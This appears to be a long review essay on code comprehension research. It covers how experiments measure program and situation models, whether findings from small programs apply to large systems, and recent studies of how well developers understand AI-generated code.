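Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, reviewed 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019. People answered questions about the code in 33 of them, worked out its output in 26, and summarised it in 22. Far fewer experiments asked people to recall the code (seven), find a bug (seven), fill in gaps (three) or extend the code (three). Seventy experiments measured whether answers were correct, and 37 relied on a single kind of measure.

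These categories don't show how many experiments separated the two models, but probably few did. Wyrich and colleagues included only experiments on bottom-up reading. In 15 of them, the researchers disguised names or removed other clues to force people to read line by line, which left readers little to build a situation model from. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) sorted 111 questions from earlier experiments. Only 27 were about the function of a program or its parts. Another 34 required people to run the code in their heads, and 30 were about its syntax, such as how many loops it had.

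Wyrich adds that the few studies comparing common measures of comprehension have mostly found no correlation between them. The measures may be unreliable, but we should also expect a weak correlation if one depends on the program model and another on the situation model.

### Six questions about the order program

Questions sorted by type of information are the most direct way to tell the models apart. Suppose some readers study the order program with its variables renamed `a` to `g`. A short note tells them that each record gives a client and the quantity that client ordered this month, and that a dummy record ends the file. They then answer these questions without seeing the code:

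| Question | Correct answer | Program model only | Situation model only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Does any counter go up only when the quantity is above zero? | No | Right | Probably wrong |
| 2. Does each pass through the loop end by reading a record? | Yes | Right | Guess |
| 3. Does the program use every value it calculates? | No | Right | Guess |
| 4. If ten more clients join the file and order nothing, will the printed figure fall? | No | Right, but slow | Right and quick |
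| 5. Is the printed figure the typical order of a client who bought something? | Yes | Slow, or a guess | Right and quick |
| 6. In a month when nobody orders, will the program print zero? | No | Slow, or wrong | Probably wrong |

A reader with both models should get all six right, and do so quickly on questions 4 and 5.

Question 1 is useful because the situation model suggests the wrong answer. A reader who knows that the program averages over active clients will naturally assume that it counts them directly. Question 6 requires both models because it concerns the division by zero in a month without orders.

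Question 4 is a weaker test because a reader with only a program model can get the right answer by following the counters, without knowing what the figure is for. Only the extra time this takes suggests that the situation model is missing. Question 3 is about data flow, which Pennington assigned to the situation model, so a researcher should report its results separately.

### Why the scores can mislead

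Pennington's professionals made more mistakes about function than about control flow, but the function questions may have been harder. Burkhardt and colleagues tried to control difficulty in their study of the university program. They dropped questions that were too hard in a pilot test and wrote two matching lists, where a question about a `Professor` class on one list matched a question about a `Student` class on the other. After the first study period, people still averaged 33.8 correct answers on one list and 37.5 on the other. If lists this similar can differ by almost four questions, a gap between scores on questions about loops and questions about purpose is very hard to interpret.

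*How (and How Not) Do Code Complexity Measures Predict Cognitive Load?* (2026) reports that when experts ranked tracing tasks by comparing them in pairs, their rankings predicted the tasks' cognitive load much better than measures calculated from the code did. Having experts rank questions in the same way before an experiment might help researchers compare the questions' difficulty. But the experts in that study compared tasks of one kind, and it is harder to judge whether a question about a loop is as difficult as one about a business.

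The number of questions matters too, because more questions reduce the effect of guessing. Someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions has a 25 per cent chance of getting two out of two right, an 11 per cent chance of getting at least five out of six, and a 2 per cent chance of getting at least ten out of twelve. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a study of programmers using the AI assistant Copilot, had eight questions covering five categories, and acknowledges that having one or two questions per category made the results less sensitive. The questions also need to cover different parts of the code, since twelve questions about one loop would mostly show whether the reader had understood that loop.

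Readers can answer some questions from the names alone. For example, anyone who remembers `average_active` can answer question 5. Renaming the variables prevents this but makes the code less like what people read at work, which is why Arvan and colleagues kept the original names in their experiment. A simple check is to give the questions to people who have seen the note and the names but not the code. If they do better than chance on a question, a correct answer to it is poor evidence that someone understood the program.

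Whether people can see the code also changes what a question tests. Pennington hid it, so her results depended on memory. Arvan and colleagues left it visible for that reason, but readers can then work out answers that were not in their mental model before the question. Burkhardt and colleagues hid the code and allowed 30 seconds per question, which they thought would guarantee that answers came directly from the reader's existing model. That seems too optimistic, since 30 seconds is long enough for a lot of reasoning, and readers ran out of time on only 42 of 5,508 answers. Asking each question first without the code and then with it would separate what readers already know from what they can find out.

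### Time, accuracy and difficulty

Arvan and colleagues tested which measures best reflect how hard code is to understand. Five experienced engineers ranked eight Java methods of about 20 lines each by difficulty. They revised their rankings over three rounds after seeing one another's reasons. Forty-four students then worked on the same methods, and the researchers compared 14 measures from that work with the engineers' average ranking.

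The comparison used a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other:

| Measure from the students | Correlation with the engineers' ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Time to work out the output | 0.86 |
| Time to write a summary | 0.71 |
| Rating of the method's difficulty | 0.50 |
| Time to answer a syntax question | −0.21 |
| Accuracy on a syntax question | −0.37 |

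A correlation of 0.86 means the two rankings agreed on about 26 of the 28 pairs of methods. But with only eight methods, just the five strongest correlations were statistically significant, and the negative ones could be due to chance. The syntax results are still a reason for caution, because readers can simply scan the text to answer a question such as whether a certain constant appears in a condition.

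These results are about how difficult code is, not what a reader's mental model contains. Working out an output mainly tests the program model, since a patient reader can work out what the order program outputs without knowing what a client is. The best measure of difficulty may therefore reveal very little about whether a reader has a situation model.

### Memory tests and summaries

Priming shows which lines are close together in a reader's memory, but not what the reader thinks they are for. Someone can recognise a running total without knowing that it adds up orders. So even if Pennington had found a strong effect of plans, the result would not have shown that readers had a model of the business.

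Free recall can also show how people group lines, as in Adelson's experiment with scrambled code. The number of lines someone recalls is much weaker evidence of understanding. Pennington cites a 1983 study by Schmidt in which programmers recalled more lines from structured but meaningless code than from code in random order. The meaningless code had no purpose to understand, so its structure alone must have improved recall. Experts can also reconstruct a forgotten line from a familiar plan, while a reader who understood a program may forget its wording.

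Readers who write a summary of a program choose what to mention. One might write that the order program "goes through the records until it reaches 999999, then subtracts and divides", and another that it "reports the typical order among clients who bought something". Good developed a scheme that codes each statement in a summary twice, once for the kind of information it contains and once for whether it describes the objects involved in terms of the program or the problem domain. This helps with a statement such as "it averages some numbers", which would be hard to code as just "program" or "situation" because it describes a function but doesn't mention clients or orders.

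However, people leave out things they know, especially things they think are obvious, so a summary is better evidence that a reader has a model than evidence that the reader lacks one. Summaries are also hard to grade consistently. When pairs of researchers in Arvan and colleagues' study independently graded the students' summaries from 1 to 5, their agreement was only 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

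### Gaps, faults and changes

In a fill-in-the-blank test, a researcher might remove line 8 of the order program, which counts the clients who ordered nothing. A reader could restore it by noticing that line 10 subtracts a value that no remaining line increases. This shows that the reader can reason about how the parts fit together, but the reader may have inferred the line on the spot or filled in what an experienced programmer would expect there.

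Planted faults can test each model more selectively. If line 9 is missing, the program never reads a second record and the loop runs for ever, which a reader can notice with only a program model. If line 13 prints `average_all` instead of `average_active`, the program runs normally but prints the wrong average. Only a reader who knows which average the program should print can notice this fault.

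David Gilmore's theory of debugging, as Wyrich describes it, fits this second kind of fault well. In Gilmore's account, programmers find bugs by detecting mismatches between their representation of the program and their representation of the problem. Finding the fault therefore suggests that a reader has connected the two. Missing it is harder to interpret, because the reader may not have known the program's purpose or may not have looked closely at line 13.

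Asking readers to modify the program can test the same connection. Suppose the company now wants the average order among clients who ordered at least five units. The obvious change, making line 8 count every client who ordered fewer than five, gives the wrong answer. If four clients ordered 10, 0, 20 and 3 units, the program divides 33 by 2 and prints 16.5 instead of 15. The original program could leave inactive clients in the total because they added nothing to it, but a client who ordered three units adds three. To make the change correctly, a reader has to understand both the new rule and why the old calculation worked.

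People learn about a program while modifying it, so modification tasks also change the understanding they measure. A correct result doesn't show where the knowledge came from. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, some questions tested whether participants knew what to modify and where, but the researchers couldn't tell whether participants had found the code themselves or learned its location from Copilot. They recommend testing people again after a delay and having them debug or extend the finished code.

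### Watching and asking the reader

Thinking aloud can reveal guesses and changes of mind that a final answer doesn't show. But explaining each step may encourage readers to look for reasons they would otherwise have ignored. In Pennington's second study, the shift towards function was stronger among programmers who talked aloud, so the results from that group may not apply to silent reading. Researchers can check for this effect by having a comparable group work in silence, as Pennington did.

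Eye tracking records where people look and for how long. It is most useful for ruling out explanations. If someone correctly describes what a line does without ever having looked at it, they must have inferred it. A long look at a line is ambiguous, because the reader may be checking how it works, wondering what it is for, or just confused.

Brain imaging is less directly related to the distinction between program and situation models. In the first such study of code comprehension, as Wyrich summarises it, brain areas involved in working memory, attention and language were more active when people read code for meaning than when they looked for syntax errors. A reader would presumably need all three to build either model. More than a quarter of the experiments from 2010 to 2019 used physiological measures, but Wyrich and colleagues consider most of the physiological studies in their review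 to be tests of feasibility.

Self-ratings are easy to collect, and students' ratings reflected the engineers' ranking of difficulty to some extent. But a reader who has mistaken a program's purpose may rate it as very easy, as the developers who misread `replaceChars` did. It would be more useful to ask readers how confident they are in each answer, because researchers could then distinguish a confident mistake about purpose from an admitted guess. Wyrich and colleagues found only four experiments that collected such confidence ratings.

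### Tasks that test something else

Even carefully designed tasks can fail to measure what researchers intend. In *A Facet-Based Perspective on Code Comprehension Task Design for Empirical Research*, Bartl, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) divide comprehension into three facets. *Analytical* thinking means breaking code into parts and working out what they do. *Abstract* thinking means relating the parts to an understanding of the whole program. *Critical* thinking means evaluating whether the code is correct, efficient and easy to understand.

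The facets only partly match the two models. Analytical thinking produces much of the program model. Abstract thinking can contribute to a situation model, but someone can also have a good overview of a program's structure without knowing what the program is for. Critical thinking often requires both models, since a program's steps can be consistent with each other and still not fit the business.

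Bartl and colleagues wrote 12 tasks and tried them on 34 people. Ten of the tasks needed revision, and many that were meant to require abstraction mainly produced analytical behaviour. In one, participants had to understand a loop with uninformative variable names. The researchers hoped that participants would recognise the overall pattern, but participants concentrated on individual elements and often confused a position in the list with the value stored there. The researchers learned this from the participants' written explanations and could not have learned it from the multiple-choice answers alone.

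The revised tasks worked better in a second trial, though it had only eight participants. Bartl and colleagues point out that without the first trial, they could have used the original tasks to evaluate a way of teaching abstraction and might have concluded that the teaching had no effect, even though the tasks did not measure abstraction.

### The smallest credible experiment

Comparing two scores can't distinguish the models, because one set of questions may be harder than the other. A researcher could get more convincing evidence by trying to improve each model separately and checking whether the matching score rises. Adelson used flowcharts in a similar way, to prepare readers for either what a program did or how it worked.

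Four short programs would be enough to start with, each about something outside the computer, such as orders or library loans. Each program has neutral variable names and a note explaining the data, and everyone reads all four. For two of the programs, readers trace the code by hand using a few made-up values. For the other two, they spend the same time with a page about the business, trying to work out what each part of the code is for. The pairings vary between readers so that every program appears equally often with each activity.

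The researchers then hide the code and ask 12 questions about each program, six about how it runs and six about what it accomplishes. Before the study, they test the questions on a few people who have read the notes and the business pages but not the code, and replace any question those people answer better than chance.

Tracing should mainly raise scores on how the programs run, and the business page should mainly raise scores on what they accomplish. One kind of question being harder could not produce that pattern, because readers answer the same questions after both activities. With 34 participants, the median for experiments in Wyrich and colleagues' review, a study would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the pattern if its average size were half its standard deviation across readers. The researchers would also have to check that the pattern held across questions and programs,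 and they might need more of both to do so.

High scores on both sets would not show that a reader had connected the two models. To test that, the researchers could give readers the code again at the end, with a fault like the wrong average on line 13. If both activities raised both scores equally, the questions would probably be measuring general understanding, and a reader's scores could not show which model the reader had built.

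## Whether findings from small programs hold for large systems

Short programs make comprehension easier to measure because participants can read all of the code and researchers can ask about any part of it. Professional programmers often work on systems far too long to read in full, and several researchers have doubted that results from short programs apply to such systems.

### The argument from size

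One reason to doubt that the findings hold for large systems is that the programs studied were short. Pennington used 15-line segments and a 200-line program. In their 1995 survey, von Mayrhauser and Vans classed programs with fewer than 900 lines as small, those with 900 to 40,000 as medium-sized, and those with more as large. They found only two experiments on medium-sized code and one on large code. In a review of research up to 2020, Heinonen and colleagues report that most studies took place in laboratories and most participants were students. Many of the studies used older languages such as BASIC, Fortran or Pascal.

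Nobody can read a large system as closely as Pennington's professionals read her longer program, which they had 45 minutes to study. *Program Comprehension as Fact Finding* (LaToza, Garlan and colleagues, 2007) studied developers working on jEdit, a text editor with 54,720 lines of code. At the pace of Pennington's professionals, reading jEdit would take about 205 hours, or five working weeks. Reading a system of a million lines would take nearly two years, and other people would be changing the code during that time.

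Maintainers of such a system therefore have to decide which parts not to understand. If they decide badly, they can miss the code that matters, however well they understand what they do read. By this argument, the classic experiments never tested this decision, because someone who has to study a 15-line segment doesn't need to work out whether it is worth reading.

That last step is too strong, because researchers have seen people read even short programs selectively. The argument shows that most experiments left out a skill that large systems require, but not that their findings about how people understand the code they do read are wrong.

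### Systematic and as-needed readers

In 1986, Littman and colleagues found that systematic readers were more successful than those they called *as-needed* readers, but the program had only about 200 lines. The systematic readers traced how control and data passed between the routines before they changed anything, while the as-needed readers studied only the part they had to change.

Littman and colleagues attributed the difference in success to what each group had learned. As Wyrich summarises their account, *static* knowledge covers what the parts of a program do, and *causal* knowledge covers how those parts interact when the program runs. A reader with only static knowledge has a "weak" mental model, and a reader with both has a "strong" one. These terms don't match the program and situation models exactly, but a reader who knows what each part is for and not how the parts interact has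 a mental model closer to an incomplete situation model than to Pennington's program model.

Koenemann and Robertson argued that systematic reading would take too much effort as programs grew. They gave 12 experienced programmers a 636-line text formatter written in Pascal, with a main program and 39 other routines. Each programmer made one change, such as adding boldface or centring the headers and footers, and had to ask the experimenter for every piece of code or documentation. Each change took 28 minutes on average.

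None of the 12 programmers read systematically. On average they looked at a fifth of the routines, which contained less than a third of the code, and they never came across any mention of another 24 per cent. They paid most attention to code they had to change or wanted to copy. They studied code that interacted with it only if they noticed the interaction and thought it mattered, and they used other code mainly to find their way around the program. Names helped a lot. One programmer who had found a routine called `putfoot` guessed correctly that there would also be a `puthead`. In the whole experiment, Koenemann and Robertson saw only two cases of someone working through in detail how a piece of code would run.

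Reading this way generally worked, but the programmers missed some interactions between distant parts of the program. Koenemann and Robertson thought most of these would have become obvious if the programmers had been able to test their changes.

The experimenters attributed the lack of systematic reading to the program's size, but they had no shorter program for comparison. At 636 lines, the program is still small by von Mayrhauser and Vans's definition, and someone reading at the pace of Pennington's professionals could finish it in under two and a half hours. The experimenters had also advised the programmers to work efficiently, and having to request the code one piece at a time made browsing slow. The programmers said afterwards that they had worked in their normal way, but a wish to finish quickly could explain the result just as well as the program's length.

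Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas, in *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*, tested whether systematic reading stops helping in a longer program. They asked 38 third- and fourth-year computer science students to make two changes to a library system with 3,600 lines of Java, first removing the books' ISBNs and then adding borrowers' e-mail addresses. The students chose their own approach. From recordings of what they did and said, the researchers identified 22 systematic readers and 16 as-needed readers.

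| | Systematic | As-needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First change correct | 82% | 62% |
| Second change correct | 86% | 75% |
| Both changes correct | 73% | 50% |
| Median time, first change | 53 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Median time, second change | 59 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Median time, both changes | 112 minutes | 107 minutes |

The systematic readers spent longer on the first change but recovered most of that time on the second. This counts against the claim that their strategy becomes useless once a program grows beyond a few hundred lines. But while 16 of the 22 systematic readers got both changes right, compared with 8 of the 16 other students, that difference could easily be chance. Students who chose to read first may also have been more careful in general.

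"Systematic" also had a looser meaning here than in 1986. Students counted as systematic if they tried to get an overview from the documentation, the code or the running program before changing anything, even if they didn't trace data through every routine. An overview takes much less time than a full reading, so it could remain practical in systems too large to read in full.

One of the as-needed students deleted the ISBN field and then followed the error messages to most of the places that used it. Koenemann and Robertson's participants had no such help. Ko, Myers and colleagues recall in *A Retrospective on How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Information About Code* that programmers in the early 2000s were moving from the command line to integrated development environments, which combine an editor with tools for searching and debugging. These tools make selective reading safer than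 it was in 1991, at least for dependencies that the tools can detect.

### How professionals decide what to understand

Someone who reads selectively on every task might still come to know most of a system eventually. Corritore and Wiedenbeck found some support for this among the 30 professionals who worked on their airline database. On average, they opened 75 per cent of the files while studying the program, 46 per cent during the first modification they made a week or so later and 39 per cent during the second. Corritore and Wiedenbeck concluded that the programmers built a broad view of the program over time. However, people can open a file without understanding it, and this program had only about 800 lines.

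*Just-in-time-comprehension vs. the Full-coverage strategy*, by Singer and Lethbridge, found less sign of knowledge building up in a much larger system. They followed one engineer for two years after he joined a large telecommunications company, meeting him every one to six weeks and usually asking him to draw a map of the system as he understood it. When he fixed bugs, he learned only as much about the code as the problem required, and he tended to forget it when he moved on.

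When the engineer added a feature, he tried to understand how all the existing features worked together, and he consulted documents and colleagues as well as the code. One engineer can't show what is typical, but he used both strategies, so the choice between them doesn't depend only on the kind of programmer.

For *How Do Professional Developers Comprehend Software?* (2012), Roehm, Tiarks and colleagues watched 28 professionals at seven companies in Germany and Spain. Each person worked on one of their own tasks for 45 minutes and was then interviewed for another 45. The researchers did not record whether people read code systematically, but they saw many ways in which people avoided the need to read it.

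Fourteen of the professionals copied existing code or documentation. Most said they copied code to save effort, and a few said they did it to avoid having to understand the code. One copied large blocks of methods from another version of the program, switched them all off and then switched back on only the ones that the compiler reported as missing. He didn't try to find out how each method worked. Another copied a piece of code instead of improving the original, because he didn't know what else used the original and couldn't test everything.

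Seventeen participants used the program's own screens to learn what it did or to check that it behaved as they expected, and 17 considered colleagues a more important source of information than written documentation. People can learn a program's purpose from its screens or from colleagues without building much of a program model.

Ten of the 28 relied on experience to decide where to start and what to ignore. All but two of these professionals already knew the program they were working on, whereas most of the classic experiments gave people code they had never seen. If professionals read differently from Pennington's participants, familiarity could be as much the cause as the length of the code.

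### What reading in pieces leaves out

One argument for applying the small experiments to large systems is that people read large systems in small pieces. Someone who opens a 15-line routine in jEdit may well go about understanding it as Pennington's programmers did with theirs.

The jEdit study partly supports this. LaToza and colleagues gave 13 developers two 90-minute tasks that involved improving parts of the program's design. After one minute, an experienced developer described a method called `getFoldLevel` as updating a cache, a store of results the program can reuse instead of recalculating. After 51 minutes, a less experienced developer was still describing the same method statement by statement. Research on chunking and plans in short programs would predict this difference.

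The more experienced developers also read about as many methods as the others but chose them better. The comparison between the groups is weak, though, because only three people counted as experts, and LaToza and colleagues included one of them partly because that person made the same changes as the other two on one task.

The same method also shows where the defence fails. Users of jEdit can fold sections of text out of sight, and the program works out a line's fold level, its depth in the hierarchy of sections, only when some other code asks for it. A routine in a different part of the program contained this line:

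```
buffer.getFoldLevel(delayedUpdateEnd);
```

The line gets a fold level and discards it. The call also makes jEdit update the fold level and notify other parts of the program if the level has changed, which might not otherwise happen near the end of a file. Programmers normally expect a method whose name begins with "get" to return a value and change nothing, so a reader could follow every statement in this routine and still wrongly conclude that the line was safe to delete. One developer couldn't work out why the call was necessary and removed it, even though a comment above it gave the reason.

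In the other task, the problem was spread across 19 methods. When a user switched from one file to another, calls through these methods made jEdit update its status bar six or seven times. Other features used many of the same methods, so deleting a call could break something else. Four of the less experienced developers removed calls they believed were unnecessary. The three experts instead added a variable that held back the updates during a switch. To see that this would work, they had to understand the control flow of the whole switch. Experiments with 15-line programs can't test knowledge of control flow on that scale.

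Half of the developers had a diagram of jEdit's main components and their connections. LaToza and colleagues saw no difference in how these developers worked, so an outline of the architecture may not help much with a problem like this one. But with 13 people, they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Reading more code doesn't always reveal the reasons for a design. When the developers studied by LaToza and colleagues couldn't explain something in the code, they had to guess whether the original programmer had overlooked a better solution or had a reason for rejecting it. Some wrongly assumed an oversight and introduced bugs, while others assumed a hidden reason and gave up changes they had been considering. In the study by Roehm and colleagues, ten of the professionals said they found it exhausting to work out the reasons behind code, but the researchers saw nobody write down the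 reasons for their own code.

### Which findings carry over

The defence is therefore good for findings about how people understand a piece of code once they are reading it, but much weaker for findings about how well they understand a whole program.

| Finding from small programs | Does it apply to large systems? |
| --- | --- |
| Experienced readers recognise familiar patterns and replace details with a label | Probably. Developers did this with the cache in jEdit, and one of Roehm and colleagues' professionals quickly recognised a familiar design |
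| Readers form hypotheses and test them | Yes. Nine of Roehm and colleagues' professionals did so aloud, as did the engineers whom von Mayrhauser and Vans recorded |
| Names guide readers and can mislead them | Yes. Professionals relied on naming conventions, and a function's name sent one of them in the wrong direction |
| People who read the whole program first make better changes | Not in that form, because they can't read it all. Getting an overview first may help |
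| Readers who relate the code to its subject understand it better | Untested. Researchers have watched professionals do this in large systems but have not measured what they understood |
| Experts overlook small errors in conventional code | Untested, though readers who skip most of the code have more chances to miss one |
| Readers build a program model before a situation model | Untested, and hard to apply to a whole system |

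The last finding is hard to apply because people know different parts of a large system in different ways. A programmer who has maintained the printing code for a year may have both models of it, but may know the billing code's purpose only from its name and a colleague's explanation, and may know nothing about the rest.

Before reading a routine called `page`, Koenemann and Robertson's participants guessed that it printed the footer and started a new page, because that is what a page command does for a user. For many routines, they never got beyond a guess. So Pennington's order could hold for each routine that someone reads closely, while for the system as a whole people usually learn the purpose of a part first and how it runs later, if at all. To test this, researchers would have to ask separate questions about the parts a person had read and the parts they had skipped.

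## How well people understand code that AI wrote for them

Someone who asks an AI system for a routine knows its purpose before any code exists, and may accept the code without learning how it runs. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested what such people understand. Their tasks differ enough to show which parts of understanding suffer, although the groups didn't divide it into program and situation models.

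### Finding faults in self-written and generated code

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, gave three small Java tasks to 35 students, academics and professional developers. The tasks were to remove the last line break from a text, turn percentages into grades, and calculate invoices for different types of customer. Each person solved one task alone, solved another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of the third. Which task was done in which way varied between participants, and nobody knew beforehand that their understanding would be tested.

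Both solutions had to pass a set of tests. The researchers then planted four faults in each, and five in a ready-made solution to the task the participant had only read about. Participants looked for the faults by reading the code, with the task description beside it.

| | Self-written | Written with AI | Unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
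| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Marks that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Results for self-written and AI-written code differed by about a third of a fault and half a minute. The main statistical analysis covered only the time per fault. People needed 22 per cent less time per fault in their own code than in code they had produced with AI, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.043). They needed 52 per cent less time per fault in the AI-written code than in unseen code (p < 0.001).

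People knew the generated code much better than code they had never seen. Some of that advantage probably came from having worked on the task, regardless of who wrote the code. The advantage had little to do with differences between human and AI programming styles, because an AI had also written two of the three ready-made solutions. One participant found the unseen code easier to follow and thought this was because a human had written it, but it was also written by an AI.

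In an unplanned analysis, Oertel and colleagues found that participants whose final code contained more of the assistant's lines took longer to find each fault. So did those who had pasted more of the task description into their prompts, and people who did both were slower than the two effects would predict separately. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who copied the most may have differed in other ways.

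Each task required only one method. The assistant was Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that the researchers ran on their own hardware with its reasoning mode off. When they gave it only the description of the grading task, all ten of its first attempts failed. Participants may have learned something about the code by repairing it. A stronger model would leave them less to repair, though Oertel and colleagues point out that its code might be closer to what a developer expects, and so easier to understand.

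The planted faults included off-by-one errors, altered conditions, changed arithmetic and an `if` in place of an `else if`. Finding these mainly required a program model, because the description on the screen told everyone what the code was supposed to do. Participants could sometimes do without one by remembering the original code, which is how they said they had found 59 per cent of the faults in their own code and 34 per cent in the AI-written code. Some of the difference may therefore come from memory for the wording of the code, which in Kintsch's terms is surface memory.

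### Recognising code and knowing what it is for

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) compared a coding agent with a chatbot. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. The agent edited the students' files directly. The chatbot couldn't see the code and gave only general help with syntax, so its users wrote most of the program themselves.

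The students then answered 12 questions that a language model had adapted to each student's own code. They could see only the short pieces of code in the questions.

| Question | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
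| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The differences on the first three questions were statistically significant. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the second question, so agent users were not much better than chance at recognising code they had just submitted.

The result on the purpose questions is only weak evidence about the situation model. One question asked what the routine that draws the board is mainly for (keeping the displayed board consistent with the state of the game), but Burkhardt and colleagues would assign the job of a single routine to the program model. Another asked how a style rule selects the parts of the page it applies to, which a student could answer from general knowledge of web design. All the students knew what the whole program was for, because the instructions had told them the rules of the game. The agent users seem to have lacked the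 link between that purpose and the code that served it, which Letovsky treated as a separate layer of a reader's mental model.

Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions about changes may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without knowing its code. In the second case, the users would have had something like a situation model without much of a program model. But one of the questions about changes was what would happen if a loop left out the last row of the board, and the answer depends on how the code runs.

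In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues found a smaller loss in a more varied group of 69 people, including 14 professional developers. Each person did one programming task with any AI tools they liked and one without, then wrote answers to technical questions about the code they had produced. The median score was 87.5 per cent with AI and 100 per cent without. The median amount of the task completed was more than twice as high with AI, so people probably had more code to answer questions about.

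These experiments can't show whether agents harm understanding more than chat assistants do. Balepur and colleagues' chatbot was more like a reference manual, whereas an ordinary chat assistant would write a whole solution on request. Their comparison shows what people miss when they stop writing the code themselves, and a chat assistant that writes it for them could have a similar effect. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a far weaker model than those used in agents in late 2026, and people might have even less reason to look at code from a better agent.

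### Existing systems and later tasks

People also use AI to change programs that others wrote. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, 15 graduate students added features to a sports website with about 3,800 lines of code. They passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it, and completed the first part of the work in half the time with Copilot. On questions about the existing code, they scored 48 per cent with Copilot and 52 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

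Everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the website, so we would expect their scores to rise. Their scores didn't rise, which hints that Copilot reduced what people learned, though tiredness could have had the same effect. Only one of the eight questions in each test asked about the overall goals of the code, which is too few to reveal a change in people's situation models.

Another way to test understanding is to take the AI away and see what people can still do. In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) had 21 students add user registration to an online shop, some with ChatGPT and the others with ordinary web search. Everyone then added a login feature without either tool. After each task, they sketched the system's architecture and answered questions about its implementation.

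Oertel and colleagues summarise the results as showing no major differences in comprehension between the two groups. Alakmeh and colleagues argue that such averages hide differences in how people rely on AI, and describe three types of developer. "Self-sufficient" developers planned and carried out their own changes. "Understanding-gated" developers made their own plan but relied on AI to carry it out. "AI-steered" developers worked well with AI but struggled without it and understood little. However, the researchers derived these types partly from participants' performance and questionnaire answers, so some difference in understanding between the types was almost guaranteed.

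The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment also had to extend their game without the agent, by adding a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Students who had used the agent did about as well as those who had used the chatbot. The agent users started with more complete code, which was associated with better extensions, but they understood it less, which was associated with worse ones. In the researchers' statistical model, these two effects almost cancelled out. Successfully changing code later therefore doesn't necessarily show that someone understood the original code.

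Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested knowledge that people could use in other programs. They asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the developers had used Trio before, and half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone took a quiz about the library without AI. The assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). The assisted group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

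The gap was largest on debugging and smallest on reading code. We can infer little from this about how well the developers understood the programs they had just produced. But someone who doesn't know what a library's routines do will find it hard to build a program model of any code that calls them.

### How people rate their own understanding

Pennington suspected that some of her programmers were confident in wrong answers. In the newer experiments, people had some idea of how much they understood. Balepur and colleagues found that agent users rated their understanding lower than chatbot users did, and that these ratings were related to their scores. Most still preferred the agent to the chatbot. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their understanding of a solution higher found its faults faster.

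The ratings may still have been inaccurate. People gave their understanding of the AI-written code a median rating of five out of five, the same as for their own code, but then missed a fifth of the faults in the AI-written code. Of the 33 people who gave ratings, 18 rated the two solutions equally, 12 rated their own code higher, and three rated the AI-written code higher.

People may be worse at judging effort. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, asked 20 computer science students to read short Java programs with and without help from Gemini. While reading, the students pressed a button whenever a device on their arm or shoulder vibrated. People respond more slowly when under greater mental load. The students' responses were 11.2 per cent slower with AI, but they did not rate the work as harder.

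### Authorship, engagement and checking

People may understand AI-written code less well because they learn code by writing it. A programmer who writes a loop has to decide where it stops, and may get it wrong a few times. Five of Oertel and colleagues' participants thought their own mistakes had shown them where to look for faults. Shen and Tamkin similarly attribute the gap in debugging to the errors that people without AI had to resolve themselves. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the seven agent users who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78 per cent on the questions, which was better than other agent users but below the average for chatbot users.

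People may also be able to understand code they didn't write if they think about it enough. Two of Shen and Tamkin's participants had the assistant write their code and then asked it questions about the result. They averaged 86 per cent on the quiz, while the four who simply delegated the work averaged 39 per cent. Balepur and colleagues found that agent users who put the requirements into technical terms understood their code better than those who copied the requirements into the prompt. Participants chose their own approaches, so people who were more interested or more able may have chosen the ones associated with better understanding.

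Research on other tasks offers some evidence that engagement affects how much people remember. Oertel and colleagues describe experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who offloaded part of a task did worse on a surprise memory test. When people had to offload but knew the test was coming, the disadvantage almost disappeared. If the same is true of programming, developers who expect to maintain generated code may learn more about it than study participants who didn't know they would be asked about it.

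A third explanation is that people hardly check what AI gives them. Ten of Oertel and colleagues' participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done". But screen recordings showed no obvious difference between how people checked their own code and how they checked the AI-written code. For example, 25 people ran the test suite on their own code and 27 on the AI-written code. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, studied 76 developers and found that those using AI focused more on evaluating and verifying code. But the people who rarely used AI were all in the group without it, so the two groups may have had different habits anyway.

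How developers check code probably matters more than how much they check it. Running a test compares a program's output with its purpose, and a developer can do that without reading the code. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, the students who understood the code better went back to look at it about 11 times on average after writing or inserting something, compared with about twice for the others. This also fits the engagement account, since rereading code is one way of thinking about it.

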